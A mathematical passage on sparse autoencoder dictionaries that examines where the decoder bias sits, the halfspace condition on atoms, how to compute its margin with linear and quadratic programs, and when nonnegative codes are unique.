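Moving b now changes the codes too, but the encoder depends on the two biases only through c = b_enc − W_enc b. If b_enc is free, it can change along with b to keep c, and so the codes, fixed. The residuals therefore still average to zero at an optimum. McDougall and colleagues use this equivalence in Gemma Scope 2, where they subtract the decoder bias during training and afterwards fold it into the encoder parameters.

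The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues has no b_enc in its formula, so this compensation isn't available. Writing D for the diagonal matrix with a 1 at each active latent and a 0 elsewhere, the stationarity condition becomes

mean of r = W_encᵀ × (mean of DWᵀr)

The vector DWᵀr contains the inner products of the residual with the active atoms. It is zero if the encoder gives the active latents their least-squares values, because the residual is then perpendicular to their atoms. Otherwise the mean residual may not be zero. If m is replaced with the mean reconstruction, the inequality holds for every SAE, however it was trained.

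Gemma Scope 2 raises a different complication. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training used a version of Matryoshka loss, which also asks the SAE to reconstruct each activation from only the first latents in a fixed order. Suppose the loss gives equal weight to several such prefixes, all with the same bias. The residuals then average to zero over tokens and prefixes together, so

m − b = a₁f̄₁w₁ + … + aₙf̄ₙwₙ

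where aᵢ is the share of prefixes that include latent i. The margin is at most ‖m − b‖ divided by the sum of the aᵢf̄ᵢ. This denominator is smaller than the plain sum, so the limit is looser. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of their SAEs on a loss that includes the language model's predictions, and for those the mean residual has no reason to be zero.

### Four points on a cross

Putting the bias at a corner has a drawback, which can be seen in a dataset of just four points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With the bias at the centre, an SAE needs two opposite pairs of atoms, as in Dorrell's cross experiment, so the halfspace condition fails. Each point has one active latent, with value 1.

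If the bias is instead at (−1, −1), the points measured from it are (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), and the two atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce them all. The condition holds with h = (1, 1), and every code is unique because the atoms are linearly independent. But two of the points have both latents active, and the code sums are 3, 1, 3 and 1. The average number of active latents rises from 1 to 1.5, and the average sum rises from 1 to 2.

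The mean activation is (0, 0), at distance √2 from this bias. Dividing that distance by the average sum of 2 gives 0.707. This equals the margin of the two atoms, so the mean-residual bound is attained here.

Other choices change the price:

| Bias | Atoms | Average active latents | Average code sum | Halfspace condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4, along the axes | 1 | 1 | fails |
| (−1, −1) | 2, along the axes | 1.5 | 2 | holds |
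| (−1, −1) | 4, one towards each point | 1 | 1.62 | holds |
| (−1, 0) | 2, along the diagonals | 1 | 1.41 | holds |

With the decoder bias at (−1, −1) and four atoms, one latent per point is enough again. But the atoms in the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) are positive combinations of the other two, so codes that use either of them aren't unique.

Among the corners, the bias (−1, 0) needs the fewest active latents on average because it is itself a data point, which needs none. Its atoms point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so (0, 1) and (0, −1) need one latent each and (1, 0) needs two. The average number of active latents is then no higher than at the centre, but the average sum of activations is still higher.

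If the data fill the arms of the cross evenly instead of sitting at the ends, a bias at the corner (−1, 0) still makes the code unique, but the code is denser than with a bias at the centre. From the corner, almost every point needs both latents, and the average sum is still 1.41. From the centre, almost every point needs one latent, and the average sum is 0.5. The central bias gives a smaller sum because points near the middle need very little activation, whereas the corner bias needs active latents just to reach the middle.

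The frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2 prevents this substitution. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive form of it entirely removes latents active on more than 10% of tokens. That excludes both frequently active opposite pairs and the always-on latents that would replace them under a corner bias. An axis that varies on most tokens must then go into the residual or be spread across many rarer latents, and the penalty alone doesn't determine the decoder directions of those latents.

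### The geometric median

In the cross, a penalty on the sum of the code favours a bias at the centre. Dorrell derives where the best bias lies in general, assuming unlimited latents and the best possible code for each activation. The SAE minimises the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the code.

With unlimited latents, reconstructing an activation x never requires more than one of them. If two atoms with different directions contribute f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, a single atom along that sum gives the same reconstruction with a latent value equal to the sum's length, which is less than f₁ + f₂. Each atom therefore points from the decoder bias b directly at one or more activations. The best latent value for x is ‖x − b‖ − λ, or zero if x is within λ of b.

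This leaves a cost for each activation that depends only on its distance from b:

- ‖x − b‖² if the distance is at most λ
- 2λ‖x − b‖ − λ² if the distance is larger

The best bias minimises the total cost. As λ shrinks, the first case applies to fewer activations, and the total becomes proportional to the sum of distances. The bias therefore approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

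The geometric median always produces a balanced dictionary unless it coincides with a data point. Where the total distance is smallest its gradient is zero, so

Σ (xᵢ − b)/‖xᵢ − b‖ = 0

Every term in the sum is a unit vector from the bias towards an activation, so it is one of the atoms. Each atom appears once for every activation on its ray. These counts form a nonnegative null vector, so the halfspace condition fails even if no two atoms are opposite.

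The weights here are counts of activations, not mean latent values, so the argument doesn't need the bias to equal the mean. The mean and the geometric median can differ a lot. Suppose one token in 128 lies a hundred times as far from the centre as the others, which are spread evenly around it in many dimensions. That token moves the mean by nearly 80% of the typical distance but the geometric median by less than 1%. The bound based on ‖m − b‖ would then allow a sizeable margin, while the sum of unit vectors shows that there is none. The first tokens of a text can be such outliers, and Dorrell dropped them from his measurements because their activations are so large.

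When λ is positive, activations near the bias leave some room. Let q be the share of activations within λ of b, which get the all-zero code. At the optimum, the unit vectors towards the other activations must cancel the vectors (x − b)/λ for the near ones, and each of these has length at most 1. A dictionary with margin t makes the average unit vector at least t long, so t(1 − q) ≤ q, or

margin ≤ q/(1 − q)

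A margin of 0.1 therefore requires at least 9% of activations to have no active latents. When one latent codes a single variable, the margin is 1, so q must be at least one half, which matches the one-or-two-latent threshold. If every token activates at least one latent, as with a typical TopK encoder, q is zero and no positive margin is possible in this wide setting.

### Why practical dictionaries may differ

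Real SAEs are far narrower than this. Dorrell proves that the problem becomes convex, so every local optimum is global, once there are N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations. He calls this setting unrealistic. A million activations would require about 500 billion latents. Even one latent per activation is impractical. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per latent.

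A narrow dictionary has to reuse its atoms, so most activations need several atoms at once, and few atoms point in the same direction as an activation. Gao and colleagues remark that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct activations perfectly but would have no structure worth studying.

Like the one-dimensional result, this one assumes an ideal encoder and a penalty on the sum of the code. If an SAE instead limits or penalises the number of active latents, as in TopK and Gemma Scope 2, and has four atoms available, a bias at the centre of the cross does as well as one at the corner (−1, −1), because each point needs one active latent either way. Even with a penalty on the sum, a shortage of atoms may move the bias. For example, an SAE with only two atoms can reproduce the four points of the cross from a corner but not from the centre.

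At any width, the sum of a code is at least the distance from the decoder bias b to the reconstruction, so the total distance from b is a lower bound on the penalty. Moving b away from the geometric median of the reconstructions raises this bound. A penalty on the sum therefore always gives some incentive towards a central bias, and the halfspace condition has to hold despite that incentive.

### How SAE builders set the bias

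Most recipes either start the decoder bias near the centre of the activations or let training move it there. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI initialize it to the geometric median of a sample of activations and subtract it before the encoder. They attribute this starting point to Anthropic's 2023 SAEs, which had the same shared bias plus a separate encoder bias. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead describe the Anthropic starting point as the mean, and add that later Anthropic releases omitted the step.

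*How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025) uses the OpenAI design to train SAEs on a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese and English model. These SAEs have no encoder bias and a shared bias that starts at the geometric median. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs (McDougall and colleagues) have both biases and start them at zero. McDougall and colleagues rescale the activations by one fixed number, which doesn't centre them, so the decoder bias has to learn the centre during training.

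Two papers shift the data before training. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the training mean from the activations of an image model, so that the latents describe variation around the average rather than an offset shared by all images. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Its TopK SAE has separate encoder and decoder biases and 128 active latents.

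Subtracting the mean m from all activations moves the origin to the mean and changes where the bias starts, but a trainable bias can still move away from the mean. For a fixed SAE, undoing the standardisation shifts the bias b and applies an invertible linear map to the atoms. Neither change affects whether the halfspace condition holds.

Gao and colleagues and Inaba and colleagues scale each input to unit length, so each token has its own scale factor. Undoing the scaling multiplies both the bias and the code by the original length of the vector. The atoms keep their directions, but the bias becomes a different multiple of b for each token. Gao and colleagues also subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates. This removes one fixed direction from the space, but it doesn't subtract the dataset's mean activation.

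### How far activations lie from the origin

Simon and colleagues measured the offset with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where μ is the mean activation and σ is the vector of standard deviations of the coordinates. ‖σ‖ is the typical distance of an activation from the mean, so when γ = 1, the mean is as far from the origin as activations typically are from the mean. They computed γ for 454 model-layer combinations, after normalising each token's vector. It was below 1 for GPT-2, about 8 for a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, and about 15 for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3.

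*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each token type, such as every occurrence of one word, and compares how far these averages are from their common centre with how far that centre is from the origin. The centre's distance from the origin grows from 35 to 379 units across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma 2. The typical distance of a token type from the centre is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in GPT-2's early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. In Gemma 2 this ratio starts above 1 and settles at 0.6 to 0.7.

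These ratios make the data look more off-centre than γ does for GPT-2, partly because averaging over all occurrences of a word removes the variation due to context, which leaves less spread to compare with the offset. Normalising each vector before computing γ may also contribute. In both measurements, the offset of language-model activations is of the same general size as their spread, far from the extremes of the protein models.

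A bias that starts at the origin can move far enough to match an offset of this size. In experiments on synthetic activations, Simon and colleagues found that the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when γ was at most 5. At γ = 5, the missing 1% is about 5% of the typical distance from the mean. If the bias is accurate in every other direction, the margin is at most about 0.05, and code sums larger than the distances would lower that limit further.

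With a larger offset, the decoder bias approaches the mean more slowly. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% of the mean at γ of about 20, but only 50% to 70% at γ of 30 or more. Latents learn to reproduce the mean faster than the bias does, because a small change in an encoder weight has an effect proportional to the size of the input. This leaves less error to move the bias. The mean-residual formula assumes a converged bias, so it is unreliable for such SAEs.

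A large offset also means that the live latents' encoder directions tilt toward the mean at the start of training. A latent whose encoder direction points away from the mean receives a strongly negative input on every token, so it never activates. With TopK, almost the only latents that ever activate are the k most aligned with the mean. For k = 64 out of 8,192 random directions, their alignment is more than about 2.4 standard deviations above average. If the encoder starts parallel to the decoder, as in the OpenAI and Gemma Scope 2 recipes, the decoder directions of these latents all have a positive inner product with the mean and therefore meet the halfspace condition.

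That is a poor way to meet the condition. The surviving latents respond more to the constant offset than to anything in the input, and at the start of training 98% of latents were dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. Starting the bias at the centre removes the common lean and lets latents on every side of the mean survive. It cut the share of dead latents to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and nearly zero on ESM3. The SAEs also learned more. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default starting point for most models.

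They found that centering changed little for language models with small offsets. Gao and colleagues similarly found that they could vary the bias's learning rate over a very wide range with little effect on the quality of their SAEs. The bias's final position relative to the mean code limits the margin, but neither result shows that position.

### A narrow cone of activations

If the spread is small compared with the offset, all the activations lie in a narrow cone as seen from the origin, and some h has a positive inner product with every one of them. The atoms need not share such an h, because the decoder adds them to the bias, and the same activations can surround the bias on all sides.

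*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar correction in research on language model embeddings. Early work described them as occupying a narrow cone, but later work found them spread almost evenly around their own centre. Most of the apparent cone was a common shift away from the origin. These embeddings are vectors for individual tokens in the vocabulary, not residual stream activations, but the geometry is the same.

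Even a bias at the origin wouldn't settle the matter. Take the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only 11 degrees apart as seen from the origin. Three different SAEs reproduce both exactly:

- With the bias at (10, 0) and the atoms (0, 1) and (0, −1), each activation needs one latent with value 1. The condition fails.
- With the bias at the origin and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each activation needs two latents, with values 10 and 1. The condition fails.
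- With the bias at the origin and one atom along each activation, each activation needs one latent with value 10.05. The condition holds with a margin of 0.995.

In the second SAE, the latent along (1, 0) carries the shared offset and the opposite pair carries the variation. The vector h = (1, 0) has a positive inner product with both activations but zero inner product with the two atoms in the pair. In general, a narrow cone ensures only that the sum of the terms fᵢ(h·wᵢ) is positive for the codes that occur. Some terms can be zero or negative if the others outweigh them. The cone would force h·wᵢ to be positive if latent i were sometimes the only active one, but an SAE with 32 or 128 active latents per token doesn't guarantee this.

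## Testing the condition on a trained dictionary

No published work appears to test the halfspace condition directly on a trained SAE, or to report a trained SAE's margin or the length of its average atom. But the test requires only the decoder matrix and a standard solver, and many SAEs have public weights.

Preparing the atoms involves leaving out the dead latents, scaling every remaining atom to unit length and converting the numbers to double precision. Many libraries store atoms as rows, so the matrix may need transposing first.

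### Quick bounds on the margin

The margin can't exceed the length of any weighted average of atoms. Three choices of weights are cheap to try:

- Half the weight on each of the two atoms with the most negative cosine ρ gives √((1 + ρ)/2).
- Equal weights on all atoms give the length of the average atom.
- Weights proportional to the mean activations f̄ give ‖Wf̄‖ divided by the sum of f̄.

Computing the first bound for 16,384 atoms requires about 134 million cosines, which a GPU can calculate in seconds. The third bound requires a sample of activations, and the calculation is worth repeating without the latents that are almost always on.

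For any unit vector h, the smallest inner product between h and an atom is a lower bound. The direction of the average atom is a natural first guess for h. If it has a positive inner product with every atom, the condition holds and no solver is needed. If not, another h might still work.

### The linear program

The exact test is a linear program with no objective:

find h such that h·wᵢ ≥ 1 for every i

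Any positive number could replace the 1, since h can be rescaled. A zero would not do, because h = 0 would then pass.

If the program has a solution h, the condition holds. If it has none, Farkas' lemma guarantees that there are nonnegative weights λ, not all zero, with Wλ = 0. In either case, h or λ is a certificate that anyone can check with one matrix-vector multiplication, without trusting the solver.

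*Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames* (Forstater and Strohmer, 2026) gives a similar program that looks for strictly positive weights with Wλ = 0. If the atoms span the space, such weights exist exactly when the atoms' cone is the whole space. This is a stricter requirement than failure of the halfspace condition. The dictionary e₁, −e₁, e₂, e₃ fails the condition, but no strictly positive weights give Wλ = 0, since nothing cancels e₂ or e₃. A test of the halfspace condition must therefore allow zero weights. The two programs agree when the atoms outnumber the dimensions and are in general position.

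### Four atoms by hand

Take four unit atoms in three dimensions:

w₁ = (0.8, 0, 0.6), w₂ = (−0.8, 0, 0.6), w₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), w₄ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)

The most negative cosine is −0.48, between w₁ and w₄ and between w₂ and w₃, so the margin is at most 0.51. The average atom, (0, 0.4, 0.3), has length 0.50, which lowers the limit to 0.50. Its direction, (0, 0.8, 0.6), has inner product 0.36 with w₁ and w₂ and 0.64 with w₃ and w₄. These are all positive, so the condition holds, with a margin between 0.36 and 0.50.

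The linear program has the solution h = (0, 5/4, 5/3), whose inner product with each atom is exactly 1.

Reversing w₂ and w₃ gives (0.8, 0, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8, 0). If we multiply the constraints for w₁ and w₂ by 3 and those for w₃ and w₄ by 4, then add them, the atoms cancel. The left side is therefore zero for every h, while the right side is 14, so no h can satisfy all four constraints. The weights (3, 3, 4, 4)/14 are the certificate of failure.

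| Quantity | Original atoms | After reversing w₂ and w₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Most negative cosine | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Bound from that pair | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Length of the average atom | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Margin | 0.48 | 0 |

The pair bound is the same for both dictionaries, although one nearly reaches it and the other has no margin at all.

### Computing the margin

The linear program accepts any h that works, including one that barely does. To find the margin, replace it with a quadratic program:

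minimise ‖Wλ‖² over all λ with λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

The square root of the minimum is the margin. The margin also equals 1/‖h‖, where h is the shortest vector with h·wᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. Slawski and Hein point out that a support vector machine solves the same problem to find the hyperplane with the widest gap between two classes. Here the hyperplane separates the atoms from the origin.

For any trial weights λ, let p = Wλ. The margin is at least the smallest p·wᵢ/‖p‖ and at most ‖p‖. In the original four-atom dictionary, equal weights gave bounds of 0.36 and 0.50. The weights (0.32, 0.32, 0.18, 0.18) give p = (0, 0.288, 0.384), which makes both bounds 0.48, so the margin is 0.48. A solver can stop once the two bounds are close enough, or once the lower bound is positive if the only question is whether the halfspace condition holds.

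Slawski and Hein recommend computing the margin before using nonnegative least squares, and estimate that this takes about as much computation as the regression itself. A nonnegative least-squares solver can also compute the margin. Each atom is given an extra last coordinate equal to 1, and the solver fits a target whose last coordinate is 1 and whose others are 0. If the fit leaves an error of length r, the margin is r/√(1 − r²).

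### Sizes and solvers

With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, W has about 38 million entries and takes up 300 megabytes in double precision. The linear program has one unknown per dimension and one constraint per atom. General solvers such as HiGHS, which is free, accept problems of this size, but they are designed for matrices that are mostly zeros and may be slow on W, which has none. An interior-point method written for dense matrices needs roughly 90 billion multiplications per step, which take a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

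The quadratic program is best solved without forming WᵀW, which would have a trillion entries for a million atoms. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm and Wolfe's minimum-norm-point algorithm can work from products with W alone.

The perceptron algorithm can test the condition in a few lines of code. It starts with h = 0 and repeatedly adds any atom whose inner product with h isn't positive, stopping when no such atom remains. Each addition raises ‖h‖² by at most 1, so after k additions h has length at most √k. Since h/k is a weighted average of atoms, the margin is at most ‖h‖/k, and therefore at most 1/√k. If the margin is 0.1, the algorithm must stop with a valid h within 100 additions. If it is still running after 10,000 additions, the margin is at most 0.01. If the condition fails, the algorithm never stops, so it can't prove failure.

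If a dictionary has millions of atoms, one can solve the linear program on a sample, check the resulting h against the remaining atoms, add those with the lowest inner products to the sample, and solve again. If the program is infeasible on any sample, the whole dictionary fails the condition, because adding atoms can't make it feasible.

### Which atoms to include

Leaving out atoms can only raise the margin, so the choice matters most when the full dictionary fails.

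Excluding dead latents is reasonable because the encoder never uses them. Their atoms aren't always arbitrary directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined the latents in one SAE of about 262,000 whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.97, and found that the neighbour was always dead over more than 250 million tokens. A near-duplicate like this hardly changes the margin, but a dead atom opposite a live one could remove it. The number of tokens a latent must be silent for to count as dead is a choice, so it should be reported with the result.

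A narrower test uses only the latents that fire in a given context. For a single token, this test is usually uninformative, because the decoder directions of a few hundred active latents in thousands of dimensions are normally linearly independent, and linearly independent directions always meet the condition. A text of 1,024 tokens with 64 active latents each has up to 65,536 activations, which may involve more latents than there are dimensions, in which case the test can pass or fail. A pass means that no nonnegative null vector exists among those latents, but codes that use other latents could still give the same reconstruction.

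Selecting atoms by their match to known features is riskier. In Bal's toy network, some pairs of features on opposite sides of one axis matched the same atom, and five such pairs accounted for every recovered feature whose latent had no causal effect. A test on the matched atoms would include each shared atom once and leave out any atom pointing the other way, so it could pass even if the full dictionary failed.

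### How small a margin is too small

A margin of 0.001 satisfies the theorems about exact codes as well as a margin of 0.5 does, but it is nearly useless with noise. At 0.001, codes for the same point could have sums that differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Slawski and Hein's error bound divides by the square of the margin, so one term alone would be about 310,000 times the noise variance for 16,384 atoms in 2,000 dimensions. Reporting the margin is therefore more useful than reporting only whether the condition holds.

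Rounding also limits how small a margin can be trusted. It can change the margin by at most the largest distance it moves any atom. Storing a unit atom in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, can move it by up to 0.004, so a margin smaller than that may be a rounding effect. In 32-bit precision, the limit is below one ten-millionth.

When a solver finds that the condition fails, its weights λ might give a Wλ of length 10⁻⁹ instead of zero, which strictly shows only that the margin is at most 10⁻⁹. If only d + 1 atoms have positive weight and they are in general position, one can calculate how much the weights must change to make Wλ exactly zero. If the change is smaller than every weight, the weights stay positive, and this proves that the condition fails.

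The margin is zero for every dictionary that fails the condition, whether narrowly or badly. Forstater and Strohmer's cosine measure distinguishes narrow failures from bad ones. When the cone is the whole space, the measure equals the radius of the largest ball around the origin that fits inside the atoms' convex hull, and the condition keeps failing if every atom moves by less than this radius. Computing the radius exactly means finding the hull's nearest facet to the origin, and a hull in thousands of dimensions has far too many facets to list. An upper limit is easier to find. If some unit vector h has an inner product above −0.001 with every atom, shifting all the atoms by 0.001 along h would restore the condition, so the radius is at most 0.001.

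### Baselines

The result for a random dictionary of the same shape, the obvious comparison, is known in advance. Forstater and Strohmer derive from Wendel's formula that about 4,800 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions fail the condition with at least 99% probability. They also show that the cosine measure of n random atoms in d dimensions approaches √(2 log(n/d)/d) as n/d and d grow. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions this is about 0.04, so a typical random dictionary fails by much more than rounding error.

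The same formula applies to a closer comparison, a dictionary that keeps the trained atoms but reverses each one with probability one half. Forstater and Strohmer prove that if the atoms are in general position, this dictionary has the same chance of failing the condition as a random one. It is also easy to choose signs that make the condition hold, by taking any h that isn't perpendicular to any atom and reversing every atom whose inner product with h is negative. Reversals leave the absolute cosines unchanged, so no statistic based only on absolute cosines can determine whether a dictionary meets the condition.

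Adding a small shared component to random atoms can be enough for them to meet the condition. A more informative baseline therefore includes one, sized so that the mean of the random atoms is as long as the mean of the trained atoms. If this baseline passes and the trained dictionary fails, the trained atoms have a large enough shared component, so the failure must come from opposite pairs or other balanced groups.

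### Reading published cosines

The most useful published figures are the antipodality scores of Sun and colleagues. The scores above 0.9 come from pairs with decoder cosines below −0.9, which limit the margin to at most about 0.22. These SAEs could still satisfy the condition, but not with a large margin. The four-atom example shows that the cosine of the most nearly opposite pair can be a poor guide to whether the condition fails.

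Other published measurements limit the margin less, or not at all:

- *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) plots the inner products between 32,000 atoms trained on DINOv2, an image model with 768-dimensional activations. The distribution has heavier tails than for random atoms, and a few pairs are nearly opposite, such as one for white and black shirts. Each of these pairs gives a bound, but the plot alone doesn't give the exact cosines.
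- *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares 22 atoms from SAEs on Google's Gemini, chosen because they respond to words starting with particular letters. The median cosine is 0.14 with 32,768 latents and 0.008 with 131,072. If the means are similar, the average of the 22 atoms has length 0.43 or 0.23. Even perpendicular atoms would give 0.21, so a sample this small can't reveal a small margin.
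- *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) averages the absolute cosines over pairs of atoms, as a guide to how many latents should be active. The square root of this average is, for a large dictionary, an upper bound on the length of the average atom. But it is a loose one. For random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, it allows 0.13, while the true length with 16,384 atoms is about 0.008.
- O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, plot each atom's highest cosine with any other. High positive cosines show near-duplicates, which don't limit the margin.

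O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts and released the weights. These SAEs would make a good first test. The smallest has no dead latents, and with 3,072 atoms in 1,536 dimensions, it is small enough for a desktop computer to solve the linear program. A random dictionary with exactly twice as many atoms as dimensions meets the condition half the time, so either result could occur by chance. Comparing the result with those for the larger SAEs, which have four and six times as many atoms as dimensions, would be more informative.

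### What the failure weights would show

If a dictionary fails the condition, the weights λ show which atoms balance one another, but the number of nonzero weights doesn't identify the cause. When the atoms are in general position, every null vector has at least d + 1 nonzero entries, and the simplex method, a common way to solve linear programs, returns a solution with at most d + 1. In 2,304 dimensions, the count would be 2,305 whether the failure came from one nearly opposite pair or from a balance spread across the dictionary.

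The distribution of the weights is more useful. One summary is 1/(λ₁² + … + λₙ²), which is 2 if two atoms share the weight equally and 2,305 if 2,305 atoms do. A nearly opposite pair can't hold all the weight, because its weighted sum isn't zero and other atoms must cancel it. If the pair's cosine similarity is −0.99, the pair can hold at most 93% of the weight.

Usually many sets of weights balance the atoms, and different solvers return different ones. The linear program has no objective, so it can be set to maximise the share of the weight on dense latents, subject to Wλ = 0. A result near 100% would mean that the dense latents nearly balance on their own, as they would if Dorrell's explanation of opposite pairs accounted for the failure. One could then remove those latents and test the rest. If the condition then held with a reasonable margin, a few two-sided variables would explain the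 failure. If it still failed, with the weight spread over thousands of sparse latents, the dictionary would resemble a random one, and removing a few atoms wouldn't make the condition hold.

Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with four times as many atoms as dimensions on ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of most of these models, a few extremely large activations put over 90% of the variance along one axis. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of the live ones, that together reconstructed this axis. Their atoms were only partly aligned with the axis, and the components pointing away from it could cancel.

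If the components of these atoms perpendicular to the axis cancel completely, the atoms' weighted average lies along the axis, and its length is their average cosine with the axis. For the most weakly aligned atoms, this cosine is only about 0.1. The cancellation therefore limits the margin, but it doesn't prove that the halfspace condition fails, because a weighted average of zero would also require atoms with negative cosines.

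The latents involved differ between training runs. Delisle and Tan found a close match in another run for at most 2.6% of them. In GPT-2, a penalty on the size of activations raised the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to 1,307 and made most of them reproducible. The weights of a single SAE may therefore reflect its random seed and training objective as much as the language model, so the test is worth repeating on several SAEs trained on the same activations.

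## What can still be unique when the condition fails

If a dictionary fails the halfspace condition, every reconstruction has infinitely many nonnegative codes, but a rule for choosing among them may still select exactly one. Two natural choices are the sparsest code, which has the fewest active latents, and the smallest-sum code, whose activations have the lowest total. When the rule selects a single code, the reconstructed vector, the dictionary and the rule together determine whether latent 907 is off.

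### The sparsest code and the smallest-sum code

Suppose a dictionary contains an exact pair, u and −u, which must contribute a net 3 along u to a reconstruction. The pair's activations could be (3, 0), (4, 1) or (13, 10). If both latents are active, subtracting the smaller activation from both leaves the reconstruction unchanged, turns at least one latent off and reduces the sum. Neither rule therefore yields a code with both members of an exact pair active.

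The same is true of larger balanced groups. In the altered planar dictionary, the nonnegative codes for any point form a ray in the direction of the null vector (1, 1.2, 1). At least one latent is off at the start of the ray, and all three are on everywhere else. The start is both the unique sparsest code and the unique smallest-sum code, even though every point has infinitely many nonnegative codes. For the point (1.6, 1.2), the start is (2, 0, 0).

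In larger dictionaries, the smallest-sum code can be unique even when the sparsest code is not. Zhao gives an example with six atoms in which 4w₂ + w₅ + 2w₆ = 0, so the condition fails. One vector has three codes with two active latents and none with fewer, so it has no unique sparsest code. The three codes have sums of 5, 0.6 and 0.33, and the code with sum 0.33 is the unique smallest-sum code.

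Zhao's test for a unique smallest-sum code doesn't assume the halfspace condition. It requires a vector z whose inner product is 1 with every active atom and less than 1 with every other atom. An active atom's exact opposite can't make the test fail, because if z·u = 1 then z·(−u) = −1. In another of Zhao's examples, the dictionary contains an exact opposite pair, but a code with two active latents passes the test. Zhao gives this dictionary's coherence as about 0.82, but the opposite pair makes it 1, so the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only for the all-zero code.

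A linear program can find the smallest-sum code, but finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. An SAE encoder solves neither problem exactly, so it may not return the smallest-sum or sparsest code, even when that code is unique. One could check this for the smallest-sum code by solving the linear program for a sample of the SAE's reconstructions and comparing each solution with the encoder's code.

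### Merging exact pairs into signed latents

If every atom has an exact opposite, the dictionary is [A, −A], where A contains one atom from each pair. With activations p on A and q on −A, the reconstruction is Ap − Aq = A(p − q), so it depends only on the signed code c = p − q.

If no opposite pair has both members active, the nonnegative code has as many active latents as the signed code c has nonzero entries, and its sum is the sum of the absolute values in c. Choosing the sparsest or smallest-sum nonnegative code over [A, −A] is therefore the same problem as choosing the signed code over A with the fewest nonzero entries or the smallest sum of absolute values, so requiring nonnegativity adds no information.

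The standard guarantee for signed codes uses the spark of A, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If a signed code has fewer nonzero entries than half the spark, it is the unique sparsest code for its reconstruction. Suppose c is such a code, with k nonzero entries, and a different code c′ with k′ nonzero entries gives the same reconstruction. Then c − c′ is a nonzero null vector of A with at most k + k′ nonzero entries. The number of nonzero entries in any such vector is at least the spark, so k + k′ is too. Since k is less than half the spark, k′ must be more than half the spark, and therefore more than k.

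In general position, the spark is d + 1, so in 2,304 dimensions the theorem covers codes with up to 1,152 nonzero entries. Computing the spark of an arbitrary large dictionary is impractical, but the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the coherence of A, which gives the usual coherence bound for signed codes.

These theorems give a misleading result when applied to [A, −A] instead of A. An atom and its opposite are linearly dependent, so the spark is 2 and the theorem covers only the all-zero code. Zhao also proves that if every nonnegative code with up to K active latents is the unique smallest-sum code, then K is less than the spark. A single exact pair therefore limits K to at most 1.

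However, that limit comes from codes that activate both members of a pair, and such codes are never the sparsest or smallest-sum codes for their reconstructions. Suppose A consists of d perpendicular atoms. Then [A, −A] has spark 2 and coherence 1, but each reconstruction has only one signed code over A because the atoms are linearly independent. Any nonnegative code over [A, −A] that does not activate both members of a pair is therefore the unique sparsest code and the unique smallest-sum code for its reconstruction.

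### Exact pairs alongside other atoms

If a dictionary contains a few exact opposite pairs or other balanced groups, the many atoms outside them can still have unique activations, even without a rule for choosing among codes.

Let L be the largest subspace inside the cone of the dictionary. An atom belongs to L exactly when some nonnegative null vector has a positive entry for it. If every atom is projected onto the space perpendicular to L, the atoms in L become zero, and the others have nonzero projections that meet the halfspace condition.

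To prove this, suppose some nonnegative combination of these projections is zero, with positive weight on at least one atom. The same combination of the original atoms then lies in L, so its opposite also lies in L and therefore in the cone. Adding a nonnegative code for that opposite to the original weights gives a nonnegative null vector with positive weight on an atom outside L, which is impossible.

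If y is the reconstruction measured from the bias and P is the projection, then

Py = the sum of fᵢPwᵢ over the atoms outside L

All the uniqueness results for dictionaries that meet the condition apply to this equation. If few enough latents outside L are active, their activations are the same in every nonnegative code for y.

For example, take the atoms (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The first two form an exact pair, and L is the line through them. Removing the first coordinate turns the other two into (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). The point (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) becomes (0.8, 0.4), so the last two atoms must have activations 1 and 0.5. Every code for the point is therefore (s, s, 1, 0.5) for some nonnegative s.

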